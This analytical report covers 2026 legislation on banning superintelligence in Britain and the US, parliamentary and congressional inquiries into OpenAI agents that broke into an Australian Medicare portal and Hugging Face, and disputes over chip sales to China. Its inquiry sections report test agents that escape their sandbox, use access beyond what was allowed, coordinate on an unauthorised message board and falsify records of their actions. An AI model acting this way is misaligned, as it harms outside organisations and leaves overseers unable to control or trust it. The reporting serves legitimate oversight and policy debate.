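The signatories asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. They wanted "a coalition of the willing", which would let talks begin without every major power. Stan lists among the signatories John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, also signed. This range of backgrounds makes the letter hard to dismiss as the work of one faction,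 but the 70 signatories are only about one in twenty of the members of the two Houses.

Sobel told the Guardian that he wanted the prime minister to set "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created". In his article for PoliticsHome, he argued that AI policy now had a place in Cabinet and that delaying international talks would make a loss of control more likely.

Ministers had been unenthusiastic about a special law for some time. In October 2025 a peer asked what powers they were considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Baroness Lloyd replied in November that its possible development "must be taken seriously", then turned to existing rules, according to Parallel Parliament. The following July a minister answered a question about AI legislation by promising the "regulation for growth" bill, Westminster Brief reported. The September refusal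 was consistent with these earlier answers, though the government also said that month it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

The bill's second reading in the Commons, the first general debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule come after those of members who won places in a yearly ballot. If MPs have not reached a bill by 2.30pm, one member can block it by calling "object". It is unclear whether Sobel's bill was debated that day. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* had warned that such bills very rarely become law. Burnham's four guardrails of 30 November did not include a ban.

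### The American bill

Sanders announced his plan on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have outlawed chatbots already on sale, which match many people at writing, translation and programming. The version of 23 September covers AI that either exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government",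 as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would apply to advanced AI, which the House bill generally defines as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but it requires developers who cross it to test the model and report incidents rather than stop. During the American pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model), or deploy one not yet on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

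The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The department would have a seat in the president's cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier models from the start of development and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. It could also raise or lower the computing threshold each year.

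Tying the pause to staffing is risky for both sides. The Senate confirms department heads, so senators who wanted a longer pause could delay the nominees. A president who wanted a short one could fill the department quickly with people who would write weak rules.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years, and companies would risk what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

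Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. This is similar to automated AI research, the term used in the British draft. Casar described the danger as superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which covers both misuse and loss of control.

Some employees of the leading companies supported the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current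 path. Their support shows that the fear is not confined to politicians who know little about AI, but the few employees who chose to speak out may not represent most of their colleagues.

The best-known sponsors are all on the left. Sanders caucuses with Senate Democrats, and Casar and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, are Democrats. More modest proposals have drawn support from both parties. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that ten Republican and Democratic House members asked their leaders that September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight.

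The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers. Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress begins, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the Senate bill in January 2027. Ansari wants a ban, a pause and regulation at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

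However, Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that although about 33 local measures restricting data centres passed in the election, voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure rather than superintelligence.

### Trump and binding rules

President Trump opposes binding limits on AI development. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations General Assembly the day before Sanders introduced the bill. He also promised not to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

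In the same speech, he ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a report in the progressive news outlet Common Dreams, concluded that he did not know the term had a specific meaning. If so, he was promising to encourage AI in general and may have had no view on machines that surpass people in most fields. The new wording would not affect the bill, which contains its own definition, but it could make the public argument very confusing.

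The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 includes some measures on national security risks, but rejects overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences before new models are released. The Sanders bill would require such a licence. The order cannot stop Congress from passing the bill, but it strongly suggests that Trump would veto it.

The administration relies on voluntary arrangements instead. In June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their frontier models before release. Lord Taylor of Warwick correctly told peers that month that the American scheme was voluntary. Landes adds that the administration treats advanced AI mainly as a competition with China. On that view, a law that stops American companies from training new models is itself a threat to security.

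### Harm to the state or superhuman ability

The British draft defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to the state. The American bill defines it by general ability or the capacity to cause a catastrophe, so each bill would ban some systems that the other would not.

| | British draft | American bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Can seriously damage UK security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Exceeds people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
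| A brilliant general system that could not overcome the authorities | Not superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| A narrow hacking system that could disable police and army networks | Superintelligence | Probably not, unless it could overthrow the government or disempower humanity |
| Earlier restrictions | AI chips, four skills and automated AI research | Training above 10^25 operations, and certain dangerous abilities |
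| Longest prison term | Life | 20 years |

The British definition has the advantage of naming what most people fear. The main definition in the British draft would not forbid a system that is better than any scientist at chemistry and physics but unable to escape human control, and such a system could be extremely useful. The weakness is that somebody has to judge whether a system could overcome the police or the army, and a capable system might hide its abilities during the tests.

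Under the American definition, the department would not have to imagine a confrontation between an AI system and the army. Tests of ability are at least possible, since researchers already compare models with people on exams, programming tasks and scientific problems. But the bill would also ban a safe superintelligence, though its sponsors would reply that nobody knows how to tell a safe one from a dangerous one in time.

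### Vague definitions

A criminal law has to be clearer than a campaign statement. American courts can strike down a law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and the European Convention on Human Rights also requires crimes to be clearly defined.

The phrase "most domains" is hard to apply because the sponsors' summary does not list the domains or explain how to weigh them against each other. A model might outperform lawyers, doctors and programmers but still manage a long project badly. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* similarly argues that because computers have been better than people at specialised tasks for decades, regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities became unacceptable.

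The word "circumvent" is a problem in the British definition because criminals routinely use ordinary software to circumvent the police. The requirement of serious damage to national security would exclude most of these cases, but a powerful hacking model could arguably count as superintelligence under the draft even if it was useless at everything else. Ministers could avoid such arguments by limiting the definition to systems that act without human direction, as Sobel's earlier clause did.

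Neither bill depends entirely on its main definition. A British prosecutor could rely on the four precursor skills, which are easier to test for than superintelligence. But "material improvement" would still need interpreting, since section 13 defines it as an increase that an expert would consider meaningful. Ministers could publish test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, though not as conclusive proof. Sections 7 and 8 use the same phrase, but the definition formally applies only to section 13, so a court might have to decide whether to use it for those sections too.

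That is one of several drafting faults. Another is that the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions is attached to the wrong subsection, which deals with reviewing a risk assessment. Parliament could correct this quickly, but deciding what counts as a meaningful improvement in an AI system's ability to manipulate people would take much longer.

The American computing threshold is the clearest rule in either bill, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. But it measures how much computing a model uses, not how dangerous the model is. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold while a harmless one exceeds it. The yearly adjustment would help only if the department kept up with the research.

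### Reach over ordinary research

The British draft would affect many people who have no interest in superintelligence. It lists acquiring financial resources as one of four precursor skills, and a program that trades shares in the City of London does this with little human involvement. If the program adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, it fits the draft's broad definition of an AI system. A bank that substantially improved such a program could be committing a crime punishable by life imprisonment if the profits were large enough to buy equipment or hire staff.

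Security researchers would have a similar problem. Defenders use AI to attack their own networks to find what they need to repair. The draft also binds the Crown, meaning the state, and has no exemption for intelligence work. GCHQ apparently could not develop an AI system that breaks into foreign computers by itself, while Russian and Chinese agencies could. No British government seems likely to accept this.

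The rule on automated AI research would also apply to universities. Researchers often have a program try hundreds of designs for a small model and keep the best. A student who did this could be committing a crime, depending on whether the program was doing AI research "to a substantial extent" and how often a person approved the next step.

ControlAI's draft partly addresses this. The burden of the prescribed precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and ministers must explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than necessary. Developers who found a forbidden ability by accident could report it under a scheme intended to protect them from prosecution. A laboratory could also keep automated research legal by having a person approve the plan at every important stage, which is roughly what the sponsors want. These provisions help with accidents and careless work, but they don't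 help the bank or GCHQ, which would be improving the skill on purpose. The proportionality rule also applies only to the precautions, not to the main offence in section 7.

An exemption for AI that can do only one narrow job would protect share-trading programs but not specialised hacking systems. The drafters would have good reason to refuse to exempt hacking systems, since the draft's definition of superintelligence could cover them.

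The American pause is much easier on small researchers, because very few universities can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. But the ban on modifying or fine-tuning a covered system could stop a hospital from adapting a large commercial model to medical records, if the final text applied to users as well as developers. It could also prevent a company from retraining a model already on sale to remove a newly discovered weakness, so the bill ought to have a clear exception for repairs.

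### Finding and punishing offenders

Large training runs depend on chips and data centres that governments can monitor, as Zac Goldsmith told the Lords in January. The British draft makes good use of this. Inspectors could compare a cloud company's customer register with its total capacity, visit the premises and test the models. They could also forbid the developer from watching or recording the tests, so that it could not train its next model to pass them.

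Smaller projects are harder to find. Somebody can download an existing model and make it better at hacking with far fewer machines than its original developer used, and no entry in a register would look suspicious. To find these projects, the draft relies more on whistle-blowers. It would protect them from retaliation and could give them immunity from prosecution if they acted in good faith. Without immunity, engineers could face prison for the work they reported.

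Long prison sentences may deter executives of large companies, who have a lot to lose and would have to involve hundreds of colleagues in breaking the law. They are less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service. Destroying a model is also of limited use once copies exist abroad, and the researchers who built it would still know how to build another.

Enforcement would be most effective in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, but federal prosecutors answer to the president, and Trump says he will encourage superintelligence. Even if Congress overrode his veto, his administration could decline to investigate, underfund the new department or appoint a secretary who never classified any system as superintelligent. The bill's supporters probably need a sympathetic president as well as a majority in Congress.

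### A ban without an end date

Several AI companies accept that development may have to slow down but do not want a permanent limit. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has proposed gradually raising the permitted level of intelligence as safety techniques improve. The Sanders bill would keep superintelligence illegal however good those techniques became.

The British draft is just as strict. When a court decides whether a developer was reckless, it must consider only precautions designed to prevent superintelligence and ignore those designed to manage its risks. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had an excellent method of controlling such a system.

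A ban could prevent large benefits if superintelligence turned out to be controllable, since it might speed up work on diseases or energy. Supporters can answer that a legislature can repeal its own laws. Landes notes that Congress would have to act again to lift the prohibition, which puts the burden on the people who want to build the technology. This is reasonable when the possible harm is irreversible. The bills would be more reassuring if they also required a regular review of the evidence, with a vote on whether the ban was still necessary.

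### Foreign competition

Critics of the American bill argue that slowing down at home would make the country less competitive. A more serious worry is that if the United States stopped and China did not, China might get the most powerful AI systems first and use them for espionage or war.

In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar proposes pursuing international agreements, as the United States did during the Cold War. His bill would make this official policy and support it with export controls that would make it harder for other countries to get what they need to build superintelligence.

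The British draft is more specific about diplomacy. It would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and ways of inducing other countries to join, though it would not require the government to secure a treaty. Britain would have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months, working with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and others. Ministers would report to Parliament each year, and the first report would have to set out their negotiating aims.

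Both bans would take effect whether or not other countries agreed to stop. The British Act would come into force three months after royal assent, and the American pause would begin immediately. During the Cold War the two sides mostly limited their weapons together, so Casar's comparison supports the negotiations more than stopping first. The American sponsors could have made their ban start only when China adopted an equivalent one, but that would have let Beijing decide when American companies had to stop.

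The disagreement depends largely on whether the winner of the race could control the superintelligence it built. If it could, a country that stopped alone would give up an enormous advantage. Otherwise, an American superintelligence would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. In that case, an American halt would remove one competitor and perhaps give negotiators more time, since Chinese developers would no longer be chasing American ones. It would not prevent a catastrophe if the Chinese developers carried on anyway.

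Britain has less to lose from going first, but for the same reason a British ban would do little by itself to reduce the danger. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could move more of its work abroad. A ban would be useful mainly for showing other governments that such a law can be written and enforced, and the present draft would need a lot of work to show that.

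## Inquiries into AI agents that broke into outside systems

Besides bills to ban superintelligence, which nobody has built, legislators in 2026 had to deal with two break-ins by existing AI agents. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. In July a large group of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents both times, and nobody had told them to attack either target.

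OpenAI held most of the information legislators needed about what the agents had done, when the company found out and why others heard so late.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The models also got into accounts on four other services, where OpenAI found no sign of wider damage.

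The fullest outside account comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, and METR says it took no payment. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their scoring system worked. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale.

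The assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The researchers did not review OpenAI's internal investigation or establish when the company first knew that its agents were misbehaving.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

The Australian break-in happened early on 19 June (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

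The later dates are known in unusual detail because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges as a timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past tests and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

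The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took at most 54 days to record the breach, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

Officials first handled the breach as an ordinary software flaw. They rated its impact as "low", and a briefing for Gallagher stated that it had no regulatory implications. Australia's AI Safety Institute came up only on 19 September, when an adviser in her office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute and suggested doing so because "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. An agency has good reason to fix a flaw before announcing it, but such an agreement would also have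 let officials influence when Parliament found out.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public in late September.

### OpenAI before the Australian committee

Parliament already had a committee that could take up the matter. Both houses had set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. The idea came from the opposition, and the Liberal Party of Australia welcomed the government's support for it in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

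The committee's terms of reference covered 13 areas, including AI's effect on national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards (summarised in *From patchwork to playbook*, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Members also had to consider whether existing laws were enough, where Australian data should be kept, and how AI companies use copyrighted work. Rogue agents were one subject among many, and the committee had to report on all of them by 30 November.

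The Australian inquiry's 12 members, from Labor, the Liberals and the crossbench, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology.

Members asked why the company had waited and why it had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon replied that OpenAI had wanted more facts before contacting anyone. Staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon conceded that both decisions were mistakes. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

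Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. A health agency with its own security team missed an intrusion for almost three months, so some smaller organisations have probably missed intrusions too.

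Kwon also said OpenAI now monitored models during training and raised an alarm if one used the internet in a way it should not. The week before, it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The company was reviewing tests back to November 2025 and would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents. That support is welcome, but OpenAI gives up fairly little by offering it, since it had already promised to report its own incidents and a law would bind its competitors too.

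Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites, but members could not check this.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, wrote in the Guardian the next day that it was "disappointing" that members had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the deputy chair, the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied any himself. Brookes (2026) described the exchange as awkward in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*. Walsh had a point, because most of the questions in press accounts of the hearing concern how OpenAI told people about the breach, and few concern why an agent without the usual safeguards could reach a government website.

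### From a letter to a planned regulator

The committee sent Albanese more than six pages of early advice on 12 October, before its final report. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and an immediate review of how the government protects its data. Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Several other proposals concerned copyright and investment.

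One member, the independent senator David Pocock, disputed how independent this advice was, saying an adviser to the prime minister had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy on which a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee worked independently. But if the prime minister's staff helped edit the recommendations, his later acceptance of them is weaker evidence that Parliament changed his mind.

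On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. Ministers said the plan was in line with the committee's letter.

The committee can be responsible for only part of this. Webb and colleagues noted in August, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach, that the government had already promised mandatory AI standards and a bill in early 2027. But Albanese had not said whom the standards would cover. After the breach and the hearing, the government specified that they would cover frontier developers and include outside evaluation and incident reports. This is a considerable change for two months, though the breach may have contributed more to it than the committee did.

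The committee has since published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, with 46 recommendations (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, 24 November). Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. A company that trained its models abroad could satisfy the requirement through AI safety institutes in other countries. This option is relevant to the Medicare case, where the agent belonged to an American company with its security team in San Francisco.

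The committee also recommended barring regulators from punishing a company based on what it had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate separately and impose a penalty based on other evidence. This is sensible while so few victims can detect an intrusion themselves, because a company that expects a fine for every report will look less hard for incidents. But other evidence could be hard to find in a case like Medicare, where the company's own email may be the only way to learn of the breach.

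None of the 46 recommendations is law, and neither is the government's plan.

### Senator Hawley's sixteen questions

The Washington inquiry began with one senator, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a Senate homeland security subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he sent Altman a letter with 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. He also requested records of OpenAI's policies and procedures and of how it had handled rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

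Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving but let the tests continue, which he called "reckless". He relied heavily on METR's assessment for the scale of the attack. But METR had not determined when OpenAI learned of the unauthorised behaviour, so its assessment does not establish whether the accusation is true.

He had a stronger case about what the outside researchers could not do. They could not question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and OpenAI had redacted important details about it. OpenAI may have had security reasons for some of the redactions, but those reasons would justify withholding details from the public more easily than from Hawley, because a Senate committee can read sensitive material in private.

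Senator Hawley openly treated the breach as a question of whether people could still control the agents. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that he sought to strengthen his case for the inquiry by citing researchers who regard advanced AI as an existential threat. That same week, Services Australia was triaging its own OpenAI incident as a possible software vulnerability. The two incidents differed in scale, and the agency, unlike Hawley, also had a website to repair.

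On the day Hawley's inquiry became public, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately demanded that OpenAI give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. This public reply did not address Hawley's complaint that the published material left too much out.

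Whatever OpenAI sent him by the deadline did not satisfy outside critics. After the November elections, Wiblin still wanted Congress to obtain "the full story" of the hack under oath, including how agents had taken over an OpenAI research cluster.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has also given members a closed briefing. Such a briefing can make them take the danger more seriously, but Hinton doesn't work at OpenAI, so he can't establish what happened inside the company.

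### A bill to test models before release

Hawley had proposed federal testing well before the Hugging Face attack. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led a Senate subcommittee on technology and published a plan for an independent body that would license advanced AI. In September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and training data. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by a hostile state. A developer that did not take part could not release its model and would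 risk a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would give the government information about models without requiring them to pass a test. The department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight within about a year, and Congress would decide later how to use the information. This made the bill easier for a Republican to support than a licensing requirement, though it still goes further than the voluntary arrangement Trump set up in June 2026.

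The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap that the bill shares with the EU's AI Act. The bill's ban applies to releasing a model, but OpenAI said the attack was mainly the work of an internal research model that it did not intend to release. The duty to supply information would help only if officials knew which internal models to ask about. Still, a department with technical staff and a legal right to the company's files would have been much better placed to investigate in July than a senator sending a letter.

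The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the Sanders bill, will expire in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Democratic control from January

The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the House result at 259 to 173 or better for the Democrats, so they would need at most 31 Republican representatives to override a veto, down from the 40 that seemed necessary just after the vote.

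The more immediate change is that Democrats, as the majority party, will chair the committees and largely control their subpoenas, so they will be able to demand documents from AI companies without the president's agreement. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, has suggested that this will involve a great deal of paperwork. Lau and colleagues list the companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the planned subjects. Hawley, a Republican, will lose his chair. If OpenAI has not fully answered his 16 questions by then, a Democrat will have to decide whether to pursue them.

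It is less clear that voters asked for this. More than half said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but the poll did not separate the two. Wiblin, who would like AI to have decided the election, ranks it only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result. But he thinks the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon together did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action.

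Responsibility for AI in Congress is spread over many committees, and some members want to consolidate it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, Semafor reported. Van Hollen had backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the Senate Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said where he stands. In 2024 a bipartisan working group he led recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little in response.

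The existing chairs have a stake in the outcome, but their argument is also reasonable. A new panel would need time to hire staff and might duplicate the work of the commerce, homeland security and armed services committees. But an incident like the one at Hugging Face involves a private company, computer security and a possible loss of control at once, so OpenAI could have to answer questions from several committees, none of which knew all the facts. Australia avoided this by giving everything to one joint committee, which also had to consider songwriters' royalties in the same few weeks.

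More than two dozen House members have already joined a less formal group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Its members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress.

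This could be useful in the first days, when a formal committee is still drafting letters. But a caucus is a voluntary association of members and cannot issue subpoenas. In a case like Medicare, its contacts at OpenAI would have had to volunteer the information, and for a month OpenAI did not volunteer it even to the government whose website its agent had entered.

### The dispute over the FRONTIER Act

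A lasting duty to report would need legislation, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, could create one. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and began reworking it after the election. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

Trahan's new version would require developers to report more safety incidents. It would also impose disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which the Sanders bill targets too. The most contentious change is probably that it would pre-empt, or override, only state laws that are less strict.

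Companies that operate across the country would rather follow one set of rules, which they wouldn't have if a federal law left stricter state laws in place. Others worry that a weak federal law could override better state laws. The dispute matters more since the election because Democrats won full control of six more state governments and may pass AI laws faster than Congress can.

Dropping Obernolte, the Republican co-author, is risky because the bill would still need votes from some Republican senators and Trump's signature. Trahan may think any bill he would agree to is too weak to be worth passing. From January she could get a stronger version through the House with Democratic votes alone, but not through the Senate.

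### What each legislature could compel

Australia held a public hearing within four weeks of OpenAI's email, but it could not make Altman attend. Its committees can summon people in Australia, but in practice they cannot compel an executive in California to appear. Kwon came because OpenAI wanted to repair relations with a government it hoped to do business with.

Parliament had much more power over its own ministers than over OpenAI. The tabled messages showed the government's nine-day delay and its low initial rating, neither of which reflected well on it. But they could not show what OpenAI's staff discussed between 12 August and 10 September, the period Briskey's committee most needed to understand.

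Congress can obtain that kind of evidence because OpenAI is an American company, and a committee can subpoena its records and question its executives under oath. Hawley began with a letter, which is the usual first step. A company faces no penalty for ignoring such a letter, although knowingly lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime. Companies often answer because a subpoena might follow.

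British committees had less to work with than either. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one involving Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting and legal access to models among the gaps in British law (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The EU's AI Office, a regulator, could already demand documents from OpenAI and did so, but the European Parliament has no such power.

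These powers are useful only once somebody knows there is something to ask about. In the Medicare case, that knowledge came only from OpenAI, which had searched its own records. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using about 7,000 dedicated chips. No parliamentary committee has the staff or computers to repeat the search, which is the best argument for the embedded evaluators that the Australian committee wants.

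## Congress and the sale of AI chips to China

Members of Congress could not easily check OpenAI's account of its rogue agents because the company held the records, but the government has its own records of chip exports. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets senior members of the responsible committees request the licensing information. In 2026 they used this access to challenge an administration that had begun to approve such sales.

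The dispute belongs to the rivalry frame because the fear is that China will obtain advanced AI. Chips are the point of control because they are harder to copy than almost anything else a developer needs. A thief can copy a finished model in minutes, and researchers publish many of their methods, but making chips takes the specialised machines that Zac Goldsmith described to the Lords. These machines come from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI.

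### The decision to sell the H200

The Biden administration first restricted Nvidia's sales to China in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the limits to cover the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier rules, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In December Trump loosened the limits much further, agreeing to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful chip. The government would take 25 per cent of the revenue.

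Trump argued that the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that his officials also said the H200 was generations behind the latest technology. Nvidia and its competitor AMD later argued that very broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster and shut American companies out of the market.

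Under a rule published in January 2026, the Commerce Department decided licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

### The Select Committee's case against the sales

The bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party did much of the early work on the opposing argument. The House created it in 2023 to investigate competition with China. It can hold hearings and publish findings, but it cannot send bills to the floor, so its members need other committees to advance legislation based on those findings.

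Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had already objected to selling the H20 to China in a July 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, writing that the chip was far better than anything China could make. Lutnick and other officials said that Chinese firms could already get chips at least as good as the H20.

Moolenaar challenged the evidence again on 12 December, days after Trump approved the H200. Press reports had said that Trump's decision rested partly on the progress of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had obtained the chip in question illegally, through shell companies that bought from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because Chinese factories would have to make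 it. If he was right, the existing controls were working and Trump was giving up an advantage gained in his first term.

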